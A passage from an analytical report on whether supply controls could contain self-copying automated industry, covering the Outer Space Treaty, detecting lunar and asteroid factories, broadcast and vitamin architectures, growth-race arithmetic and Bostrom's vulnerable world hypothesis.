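| M (metallic) | About 8% | Iron and nickel | Water, carbon, silicates |

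He would build on a C-type or S-type asteroid, because melting oxides into glass rods and tiles is easier than refining metal. An industry that made steel, plastics and electronics would have to combine material from more than one type. Copper would still be a problem, since common meteorites, which are pieces of asteroids, contain only around 100 parts per million, compared with about 5,000 in ore mined on Earth. Sunlight in the middle of the main belt is about a seventh as strong as at Earth, so solar collectors there must be about seven times as large to collect the same power.

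Metzger and colleagues expect robots to set up supply routes between regions, with metals mostly from the asteroid belt, and water and carbon mostly from farther out. New chokepoints could therefore appear in space. On the Moon, the best sites are close together, because the ice lies in polar craters and the steadiest sunlight falls on nearby ridges. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, calls the poles prime real estate. Whoever occupied the best sites first could make lunar industry much harder for everyone else without controlling anything on Earth.

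### Which law covers a factory made of lunar metal?

The main legal text is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the leading space powers have joined. It covers the Moon by name, so the Stimson Center's claim that no treaty in force governs activities there is too strong. The treaty does lack detailed rules on mining. Three of its articles matter most here.

- **Article II** forbids any state to appropriate the Moon or another celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way.
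- **Article VI** makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and continually supervise.
- **Article VIII** lets a state keep jurisdiction and control over an object launched into space if the object is on that state's register.

If a company lands a seed on the Moon and the seed builds a second factory out of lunar metal, Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars the company's home country from claiming the ground beneath either factory. Whether the company owns the metal it has dug up is disputed. A 2015 US law gives American citizens the right to own and sell resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. In 2020 NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, partly to establish that such sales are normal practice under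 the treaty.

The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven partners launched the same year, support this reading. They state that extraction does not in itself amount to national appropriation, and they provide for "safety zones" around a site, where others should coordinate before acting. The accords are political commitments and are not legally binding. In a chapter of *The Commercial Lunar Economy Field Guide* (Nayak, 2025), Pete Worden, a retired US Air Force general, counted 43 signatories and considered the accords fully compliant with the treaty. China and Russia have not signed. The 1979 Moon Agreement, which calls for an international regime to govern mining, has had little effect because, as *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials* notes, no major spacefaring state has ratified it.

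Article VI would cover both factories, because it applies to activities, whatever the machines are made of. Country A would have a duty to supervise them, and other governments could hold it to account if it did not. But the treaty sets no standard for supervision and creates no inspection body. A company could also move its headquarters to a country with looser supervision, as shipowners do when they choose where to register their ships, and governments might then disagree about which of them was responsible.

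Local material makes the biggest difference under Article VIII. Country A has jurisdiction over the seed because it was launched from Earth, but nobody launched the second factory, so its status is less clear. The article mentions objects "constructed on a celestial body", but only in a sentence about ownership, and lawyers could read that phrase to mean structures assembled from launched parts. Country A could argue that its jurisdiction extends to the imported chips inside the second factory. That argument would fail for a sixth-generation factory, which would contain nothing from Earth. Country A's legal claim and its practical control would both weaken as imports dwindled.

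Article XII of the treaty also lets member states inspect stations and equipment on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. Only a government that can send someone there can use this right. The article may not apply to a free-flying station, such as the one Jensen would make out of an entire asteroid.

The Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step Memo* (2023) proposes the modest step of adding a registration process for mining on celestial bodies to existing United Nations guidelines, since amending the treaty could take a decade. A register that listed each factory and what it had built would close much of the gap in Article VIII. But registration would be voluntary, and owners trying to escape control would be the least likely to register.

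The Outer Space Treaty does not forbid a self-copying industry. Article IV bars nuclear weapons from orbit and military bases from celestial bodies, but a government could authorise itself to build an ordinary factory on the Moon without breaking any rule. It could also leave the treaty on a year's notice.

### Seeing a distant factory

A launch from Earth is nearly impossible to hide, because early-warning satellites watch for the heat of rockets. The purpose of the cargo is easier to hide. Tracking between the Earth and the Moon is still patchy, and Worden lists complete awareness of what moves there as a top priority for the coming years.

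A lunar factory could not stay secret for long. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed the Apollo landers and the astronauts' tracks. Mining might be done underground to avoid radiation, as Metzger suggests, but the solar panels would have to stay on the surface, and the spoil would lie there too unless the owner put it back in the mine.

A factory would be easier to hide on an asteroid than on the Moon. Metzger counts more than a million asteroids wider than a kilometre. Between 1991 and 2016, spacecraft flew past 12 asteroids, about one every two years, and at that rate visiting all the larger ones would take two million years. Telescopes can survey many more, and they can look for waste heat, since nearly all the energy a factory uses eventually leaves it as heat.

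How soon astronomers would notice a factory depends on its size. A dark asteroid one kilometre across in the main belt absorbs roughly 150 megawatts of sunlight and radiates it again as heat. A reactor and a 64-kilowatt seed would add about 0.04 per cent to that heat, far less than the uncertainty in any measurement. Metzger's fifth generation uses about 32 megawatts, which would add about a fifth. Astronomers might attribute that to an error in the asteroid's estimated size or colour. An industry that used as much energy as the United States would give off some 20,000 times as much heat as the asteroid itself, which would be obvious. These simple estimates assume nuclear power. A factory powered by the sunlight falling on its asteroid adds no heat until its collectors extend beyond the asteroid's edges.

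Growing from the seed to the fifth generation takes about nine doublings. If each doubling takes a year, an asteroid factory could operate for about nine years before its heat revealed it, though the original launch or any radio traffic might reveal it sooner. Watching what leaves the Earth and the Moon is therefore a much better way to find such a factory than searching the sky.

### Getting there in time

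The Moon is close enough for a quick response. Apollo crews reached it in three days, and a radio signal takes about 2.5 seconds to make the round trip. Even that delay rules out some kinds of remote control. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* calculates that an operator on Earth could correct a lunar robot's movements only about once every 20 seconds, so the robot has to handle anything that involves quick contact on its own. Metzger and colleagues suggest that operators steer a simulated robot, which the real one then imitates.

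A signal takes between half an hour and an hour to reach Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, and return. A spacecraft on the path that uses the least fuel takes about 15 months, and suitable departure dates are about 15 months apart. A government that detected a factory there would need between 15 and 30 months to reach it, plus the time to decide what to do and build the spacecraft. In those 15 to 30 months, a factory that doubles every year would grow to between 2.4 and 6 times its original size, or to between 4 and 17 times at the rate that Metzger and colleagues expect.

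Fuel makes a large expedition expensive. In their plan, the six spacecraft bound for the belt weigh 192 tonnes with cargo and need about 1,400 tonnes of propellant. The owner of a lunar industry could make that propellant on the Moon. Someone who had to launch it from Earth would be at a great disadvantage against an opponent already settled in space.

Destroying a factory on an asteroid is easier than visiting it. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into an asteroid about 160 metres across, some 11 million kilometres from Earth, at around six kilometres a second. At that speed each kilogram carries the energy of about four kilograms of TNT. Solar collectors and radiators are large, thin and hard to shield, and an asteroid's orbit can be predicted years ahead. A single undefended site would be vulnerable, but an industry with thousands of sites, its own telescopes and the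 capacity to build interceptors would not be, so the chance to use force shrinks each time the industry doubles in size.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes this kind of first-mover advantage. A leading country or company could put large solar farms in space or on the high seas and create a presence that is "difficult to challenge despite legal ambiguities and controversy". The paper calls for early work on property claims beyond Earth.

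### How far anyone has got

Industry in space is tiny. By 2025 five countries had landed a working spacecraft on the Moon: the Soviet Union, the United States, China, India and Japan. Private companies had begun to follow. Firefly's Blue Ghost completed its mission in March 2025, but two landers from Intuitive Machines ended up on their sides. Asteroid work was at an even earlier stage. The two most successful sample missions, Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx, brought back about 127 grams in total. The mining start-up AstroForge launched a scouting probe in February 2025 and soon lost contact with it.

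Very little manufacturing has been done beyond Earth. A device on a NASA rover made small amounts of oxygen from the Martian air, but *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, in its October 2026 review, still lists extracting oxygen and metals from lunar soil as demonstrated only on the ground. The European Space Agency's metal printer on the space station weighs 180 kilograms and had produced its fourth sample by July 2026. NASA plans a lunar reactor of at least 100 kilowatts, enough for one of Metzger's first-generation sets, and a January 2026 agreement aims to have it ready by 2030. NASA had also cancelled a mission to service satellites in orbit, a far simpler task than running a mine, after cost and technical problems.

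Plans for industry on the Moon are more ambitious than anything achieved there so far. The Stimson Center reports that NASA wants a Moon base by 2030 and that China intended to build a nuclear-powered one by 2028. The studies that Nayak collected for DARPA, the US military's research agency, cover mining, metals, power, landing pads and a lunar railway, on a ten-year horizon. These studies are only analyses, written by companies that hope to win the work.

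The October 2026 review describes pilot plants for local resources as a credible goal within 10 to 20 years, and projects that an industry able to renew most of its own equipment would take several further decades. In its model of a possible intermediate stage, a pilot plant with about 123 tonnes of imported machinery and power equipment would make 100 tonnes of products a year and still need about 15 tonnes of parts and consumables from Earth annually. These figures are illustrative, but at that rate the plant would take more than a year to make its own weight in products, compared with under four months for Metzger's first set.

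### Distance against dependence

Those who think distance would defeat enforcement can accept all of this, because their concern is what happens after the first factory becomes independent. A participant in *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum discussion, calculates that a colony of a million tonnes that doubled every month could take the planet Mercury apart in about four years, if it could get rid of the heat. Metzger and colleagues have a milder version of this worry. They call space industry a national security risk because the first country to control such an industry would keep a perpetual lead over any country that started later. Even a short lapse in enforcement could be enough to lose control, since a controller who acts two years late may face an industry many times larger.

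Falling launch prices strengthen this case. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* reports that reaching orbit cost roughly $50,000 a kilogram on the Space Shuttle and costs less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and that SpaceX is aiming for about $10. Landing 12 tonnes on the Moon means putting about 48 tonnes into orbit, which would cost about $72 million at the Falcon Heavy price and under $500,000 at SpaceX's target. Landers, robots and operators would cost far more, but the cost of launch would no longer keep anyone out.

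The opposing view is that the important controls all apply before industry could escape. Anyone attempting it would need rockets, landers, advanced chips, robots able to work without people, and probably a crew, all of which must come from Earth. Few organisations have the transport. A commenter on *Space governance problem profile* argues that SpaceX is very well placed to dominate any early settlement of the Moon or Mars. A launch company can refuse to carry cargo, just as ASML can refuse to sell its chipmaking machines. For the first decades, the factories would also need electronics and repairs from Earth. If the slower estimates of printing speed are right, this dependence could last about half a century.

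The argument that industry in space would depend on Earth is better supported for the next few decades, because it describes existing equipment, while the case for escape relies on several machines that nobody has built. It gives much weaker grounds for expecting controls to last for centuries. Over that time launch will probably become cheap and common, and a single seed factory that escaped would be enough to defeat the controls. Estimates of how long the dependence would last also assume human engineers or modest automation. AI that could do all the design and repair work would shorten it, but nobody has calculated by how much for conditions on the Moon.

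Another participant in the *3 stages* discussion doubts that space deserves so much attention, because anyone able to build a self-copying industry on an asteroid could presumably build one on Earth, where the materials and customers already are. The contest would then depend on who had the larger economy overall. This is a good reason to think that a country under embargo would start at home. The country would want the Moon mainly as a shelter from attack or inspection, and before going there it would have to solve at home most of the problems the embargo created.

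The organisations best able to put a seed factory beyond Earth's control are those that already have rockets and much of the chip supply. The United States has both, and China has rockets and a growing chip industry. A group trying to escape supply controls would find it very hard to get a seed factory into space. A government that runs those controls, or a company it fails to supervise, could do so much sooner, and other governments could then no longer restrain it by withholding supplies.

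## Which controls could survive self-copying industry, and is a temporary one worth having?

The argument that every supply control is temporary works only if someone can obtain a seed and run it where the controllers cannot stop it. On Earth, that depends more on politics than on distance. Factories need land, power and a government that tolerates them, and someone looking for a host could approach nearly 200 governments.

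### Would every government refuse?

Binder expects that "someone would say yes" to the build-out because the places that permitted it would collect the profits. Even a worldwide ban would have to last indefinitely, since a country that broke it would be vastly richer within a few years.

He argues that governments also have a military reason to say yes. An automated economy could outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon, from shells to drones, and would need few people to make or use them. A country with a small population and plenty of raw materials could therefore become a great military power. If he is right, the possible defectors include many more countries than today's great powers.

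A control is hard to maintain if it depends on the restraint of many countries. Suppose 50 countries could each build such an industry, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of deciding to. There is then an even chance that at least one will decide to within 14 years. For an even chance that none does in 10,000 years, the yearly chance per country would have to be about one in 720,000. This calculation treats the decisions as independent, but a government would be less likely to build if it expected punishment, and more likely if its neighbour had just decided to.

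Most countries that could have built a nuclear bomb chose not to, which gives some comfort. But a bomb does not make a country rich, and many of those governments held back partly to protect their trade. With automated factories, the economic incentive would be to build them. Forethought accepts that people may choose not to automate all physical work, but expects economic incentives to push them to do so eventually.

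Binder makes a good case that some government would want this industry. He says less about whether that government could get it. A poor country with rich iron ore might decide at once to build it and still have no AI, chips or robots. Other governments would also have some time after its decision to act before its industry became dangerous.

### Stopping the first seed

Ordinary contraband does harm in proportion to the amount that gets through. If customs officers stop 99 per cent of smuggled chips, buyers get 1 per cent of what they ordered. But a seed that gets through can make more seeds. If officers stop 99 per cent of smuggled seeds, there is an even chance that at least one of 69 attempts will succeed, and after ten doublings a single seed has become 1,024.

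People who study molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of tiny machines to build things by positioning individual molecules, faced this problem decades ago. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, warns that a ban that is 99.99 per cent effective could leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who evade it. He adds that controls on fissile material have partly worked because it is scarce, whereas mature nanotechnology could run on carbon, which is abundant.

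One proposal is to give the first seeds to a body that many governments trust. The Kurzweil Library's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* reports that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research group, favoured an early and closely guarded international programme because it expected this to keep the most control in the long run. The group also warned that small factories would be easy to smuggle and copy, and that rules that were too strict would create a black market for them.

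An industrial seed would be bulkier than a molecular one, but perhaps not bulky enough to be easy to control. The seed in the Princeton thesis described earlier has about 8.9 tonnes of machinery, which one lorry could carry. *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, a set of personal notes, suggests designing machines so that the smallest unit able to copy itself is up to a metre or more across, instead of the size of a cell. The notes estimate that this would cut the risk of runaway copying by a factor of about a quadrillion. The idea also applies to factories, but designers who want to send a seed to the Moon have a strong reason to make it as small as they can.

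Inspectors would also struggle to recognise a seed on Earth, because excavators, furnaces, machine tools and robot arms are ordinary goods that an owner could buy separately. The unusual ingredients are the AI that runs them and the chips that run the AI, so a control on seeds would in practice be a control on those. Governments have begun to try this. According to Binder, the United States temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 days after its release, because of its hacking abilities. A government can evidently act fast against a model that one domestic company runs on its own computers, but it could do little about a model whose files had already leaked.

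Even perfect inspections would leave a large gap, because a country with steelworks, chip plants and robot makers already has most of a seed. China could start from its existing industry without importing any special set of machines. Seed controls therefore restrict small states and private groups much more than the large industrial countries, which are most able to build a dangerous industry quickly.

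### Factories that cannot run alone

Suppliers could instead offer machines that need outside help to keep working or multiplying. Freitas and Merkle describe two such designs. One, the vitamin architecture, makes the machine depend on an import, as Ellery's lunar factories would depend on salt from Earth.

Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture controls replication by limiting access to instructions instead of materials. Von Neumann's self-replicating machine and bacteria both carry their own instructions. Merkle instead separates the constructor, which does the building, from the computer that stores the plans. One central computer broadcasts each step to many constructors at once, and they carry it out without ever storing the whole plan. The constructors stop working if the broadcast stops.

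Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell, in which the nucleus sends copies of its instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins. The arrangement makes each constructor smaller and simpler, and an operator can switch them all to a new product at once. Freitas and Merkle call it "inherently safe" because no constructor can work by itself. A lunar factory under radio control from Earth would share this property.

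The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, turned such ideas into guidelines after a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The main rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers should make the machines depend on an artificial fuel or vitamin, on broadcast signals, or both, and program them to stop on a set date. Machines should keep a record of their copying. Any plans they carry should be encrypted so that a copying error scrambles them, which prevents a faulty machine from passing on its faults and evolving.

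The guidelines are voluntary. Jacobstein points to an encouraging precedent from the 1970s, when privately funded laboratories kept following the American rules on genetic engineering although they did not have to. Lawmakers have shown less interest. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill calling for a study of safety standards for nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines, but the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

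Freitas and Merkle think that broadcasts and vitamins together rule out almost any chance of copying outside a highly artificial setting. That is plausible for accidents, and for a thief who steals a constructor without the computer. But these controls don't constrain an owner who wants independence, because the owner controls the transmitter and chooses the design. Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get round most built-in controls. A government under embargo that designed its own factories would have no reason to make them depend on outside supplies.

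Incomplete machines make more sense as a condition of sale. A country that was ahead could offer others factories that ran only on its signal, which would give the buyers less reason to develop their own. A broadcast gives the seller more control than a vitamin. A vitamin limits how many copies a buyer can make, but the buyer could use those copies to build machine tools, and then an unrestricted factory. Under a broadcast system, the seller chooses every product and can refuse to send the plans for machine tools. Buyers would probably resent this dependence. Japan spent heavily on an alternative supply after losing Chinese rare earths for about two months, and a country whose entire industry could be shut down overnight would have far more reason to develop an alternative.

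### Watching industry grow

An owner can hide a seed in a warehouse, but an industry that keeps doubling soon grows too large to hide. The table scales up the figures for NASA's 100-ton lunar seed, which needed about 1.7 megawatts of electricity, and assumes a doubling every 1.2 years.

| Doublings | Years | Machinery | Electricity | Roughly as much as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 tonnes | 1.7 megawatts | A large hospital |
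| 6 | 7 | 6,400 tonnes | 109 megawatts | An electric steelworks |
| 10 | 12 | 102,000 tonnes | 1.7 gigawatts | Two large reactors supply |
| 13 | 16 | 819,000 tonnes | 14 gigawatts | The Netherlands |
| 16 | 19 | 6.6 million tonnes | 111 gigawatts | Japan |

A factory designed for the Moon is a poor guide to power use on Earth, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. If real factories need more power per tonne, watchers would notice them sooner. Satellites can also measure their waste heat. Digging the factory into a hillside would hide the building but not the power lines, spoil heaps or ore lorries.

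If watchers notice the industry when it uses as much power as a steelworks and want to stop it before it uses as much as the Netherlands, they have seven doublings in which to act. That is about eight years at the growth rate in the table. If factories doubled every four months, the fastest of Binder's central estimates for improved methods, those doublings would take little more than two years.

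There would be less warning in a large country, where new industry can be hidden among the old. By the formula in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, a robot industry that received 0.1 per cent of national output each year and grew at a rate of 0.59 would reach 1 per cent of the size of the existing economy in about four years and 10 per cent in about eight. In a country as large as the United States, 1 per cent is less than half of a normal year's growth, so national statistics would not reveal the new industry and inspectors would have to find the individual sites.

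Jacobstein expects treaties to be easier to verify when the inspectors have better technology than the people they inspect, and he thinks unpredictable inspections followed by swift penalties could deter violators. Both conditions favour a leading power that checks on weaker ones, but they would not help much if two equal rivals had to check on each other.

Power use and heat output show how large an industry is but little about what it makes. A centrifuge plant that produced enough uranium for one bomb a year would need very roughly a hundred kilowatts, a small fraction of what the seed uses. The Soviet Union's first centrifuge plant stayed secret for about 34 years. Monitoring power and heat is therefore much better suited to enforcing a limit on total capacity than to enforcing a ban on one product. But such a limit is hard to negotiate if ordinary automated industry is spreading at the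 same time, because every country would be building power stations and mines for reasons it considered innocent.

Detecting an industry also does not stop it, as the enrichment programmes of Pakistan and Iran showed. To use an eight-year warning, governments would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a violation and who will respond.

### If the controllers grow too

Governments that try to hold back a defector could also expand their own industry to keep the defector from catching up. If both grow at the same rate, the ratio of their production stays constant. With annual doubling, for example, a two-year lead means the governments produce four times as much as the defector, whose share of the combined total stays at one fifth.

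The ratio stays constant only while both sides grow at the same rate. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output and gave the rest to its people would double every 20 months. The table shows how controllers who do this, and controllers who reinvest everything, would compare with a defector who reinvests everything and doubles each year. Capacity is in multiples of the defector's starting size.

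| Year | Defector | Controllers, reinvesting everything | Controllers, reinvesting half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 32 | 14 |
| 5 | 32 | 128 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 512 | 73 |

If the controllers let their people consume half of output, they lose a fourfold lead over a defector in five years. To keep the lead, they have to consume as little as the defector, which is why Binder expects rival countries to reinvest most of what they make.

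If everyone else stood still, a defector that started with 1 per cent of the world's output and doubled it every year would overtake them combined in under seven years. But if the others started three years after the defector and followed the same path, the defector would have grown eightfold in the meantime, and their combined output would settle at about 12 times the defector's. Governments could therefore refrain from building such an industry for as long as nobody else built one, provided they could start quickly when someone did. This weakens the argument that everyone must build one because someone would. However, a single defector could end the restraint for everybody, because the others would respond by building too.

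The same growth would be alarming in the wrong hands. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world*, a podcast conversation between Tom Davidson and William MacAskill, raises the possibility that one leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. A country with a quarter of the world's output that doubled every year while the others stood still would pass them all combined in about 19 months. The podcast also suggests that an economy twice the size of its rival's could have a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. This is presumably because economies now take about 30 years to double, so a twofold gap in size is treated as 30 years of progress. That analogy is loose, because more steelworks do not by themselves produce better designs. Davidson and MacAskill also consider whether authoritarian governments would have a structural advantage in this race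 and might win it even after losing the race to advanced AI, in which case the countries imposing supply controls might not be the ones in the lead.

### Relative strength or absolute capability

Keeping pace with a defector helps only if the danger lies in being weaker than the defector. Suppose a country needs 100 units of capacity to build some terrible weapon. In the table above, controllers who reinvest everything reach 100 after about four years and eight months. The defector reaches it two years later, even though the controllers have kept their fourfold lead.

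In conventional war, the ratio between the two sides' forces matters most. An army with a thousand drones is formidable against an opponent with a hundred and weak against one with a million. The race for the best chips is also about who is ahead. A pathogen that could kill hundreds of millions of people, however, is dangerous whatever the size of its maker's economy. Nuclear weapons fall between these cases, since an arsenal a tenth the size of a rival's may be enough to destroy the rival's cities, although a larger arsenal can still deter an attack.

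Controllers could sometimes move a threshold by using their extra capacity for defence. If they could build enough vaccine plants and air filters to stop any outbreak, a defector who had made a pathogen would gain little from it. This works when protection takes less capacity than attack, or when the controllers' lead is large enough to cover the difference. They may not have enough capacity to protect against a thousand warheads.

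The long reflection needs both kinds of control. To prevent one culture from conquering the rest, the others would have to match its strength, which they could do by growing together. To prevent anyone from settling other star systems, they would have to stop the first ship, because nobody could recall it after launch. But equal growth would bring every party closer to being able to launch one.

### Bostrom's case for policing and global governance

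Some capabilities might be so dangerous and so easy to acquire that withholding supplies could never contain them. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of those drawn so far are white (beneficial) and some are grey (moderately harmful or mixed), but none has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

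Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Secrecy would have failed, because others would have made the same discovery. Governments might have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but many cities would still have burned. In fact, the material for a bomb is very hard to make, which Bostrom attributes to luck. He thinks restricting materials works very well against some threats but is useless when the ingredients are already everywhere or the economy needs them in too many places. Self-copying industry would make such restrictions useless against more technologies, since an owner who can make anything has no scarce ingredient left to buy.

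His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means at least the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a halving of world output for more than a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts, there is no dependable way to solve problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

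Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe. He dismisses a general halt to technology as unrealistic and disastrous in itself, and a worldwide change in human motives as nearly impossible. That leaves extremely effective preventive policing, to deal with individuals, and strong global governance, to deal with states. He sketches an extreme form of policing in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers review the recordings. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

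Applied to self-copying industry, policing would catch a group with a seed in a shed, and global governance would restrain a country with a million robots. Bostrom mentions that automated manufacturing might make physical resources more valuable, and so make conquest profitable again. He also notes that, for his hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose safety on everyone else would be sufficient. A country that had outgrown the rest of the world would be that strong.

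The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that continued technological development is not guaranteed. The first objection is weaker than it seems, because Bostrom's argument needs only a few such people. He estimates that halving their number would cut the risk from easy weapons of mass destruction by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows in advance whether a given weapon would need one user or thousands to cause disaster. The second has more force here, because a long reflection would be a deliberate attempt to hold back some development.

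Critics also disagree about what he recommends. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* insists that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only for a biological weapon so powerful that a single use could kill billions. The claim in Bostrom's paper is somewhat broader, covering any technology that lets individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials. But he does not recommend surveillance for every risk, and he does not judge whether its benefits outweigh its harms.

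He admits that those harms could be severe. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government that fell to a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. People who believed everything they said was recorded might also become cautious and conventional. That would nearly defeat the purpose of a long reflection, which is to let people question views that nearly everyone around them holds.

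### What people could do with the delay

A supply control that will eventually fail can still last long enough for governments to agree on a more durable arrangement. Bostrom expects such agreements to be slow, because someone has to explain the need, answer objections, settle the details and build the institutions. Reluctant countries and opposition at home often delay progress for decades. The Cold War powers agreed to only limited cuts in their nuclear arsenals after decades of effort, even though both sides accepted that the danger was real.

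Other agreements came faster. Governments opened the Outer Space Treaty for signature ten years after the first satellite, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years after the first atomic bomb. Nuclear exporters published common export rules four years after India's test, but the UN took another 26 years to require all countries to adopt such controls.

By the estimates in this report, a control on leading-edge chips might hold for 10 to 20 years against a fully automated rival, and a control on older chips for three to six years. The table shows the chance that an agreement arrives before the control fails, assuming the same chance of agreement each year.

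| Even odds of an agreement within | Control lasts 5 years | Control lasts 15 years | Control lasts 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 29% | 65% | 88% |
| 20 years | 16% | 41% | 65% |
| 40 years | 8% | 23% | 41% |

If an agreement has even odds of arriving within 20 years, extending a control from 5 years to 15 raises the chance of reaching it in time from 16 per cent to 41. Negotiations rarely finish in their first year or two, so the figures for the shortest controls are probably too high. The countries that hold the chokepoint could improve the odds by offering to sell the input in exchange for inspections. That offer loses value as the rival gets closer to making the input itself, so they would do best to make it early. An agreement can also fail after it is signed. Jacobstein notes that the treaty banning biological weapons was violated on a massive scale from the beginning.

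A series of temporary controls would almost certainly fail to sustain a long reflection. If each control lasted 15 years, covering 10,000 years would take 667 of them. Even if each handover had a 99 per cent chance of success, the odds of completing the series would be about one in 800. For a long reflection, a supply control is useful only if people use the time to replace it with something of a different kind.

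Postponing automation everywhere would also postpone its benefits. Binder thinks that within a decade or so of full automation, governments could give every human the living standards of a wealthy American if they chose to. Jacobstein similarly says that people, especially those who suffer least from poverty and disease, should not lightly give up the chance to reduce them with nanotechnology.

Bostrom proposes a selective policy he calls differential technological development, in which governments would slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as tools for spotting disease outbreaks or hidden weapons programmes. He thinks this can gain a little time, though it cannot solve a problem that persists because attack remains easier than defence. He would discourage, for example, research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bomb material easier to produce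 and would at best make nuclear electricity slightly cheaper. The public would lose very little from a ban on that research, whereas a ban on self-copying factories would mean forgoing nearly everything they could make.
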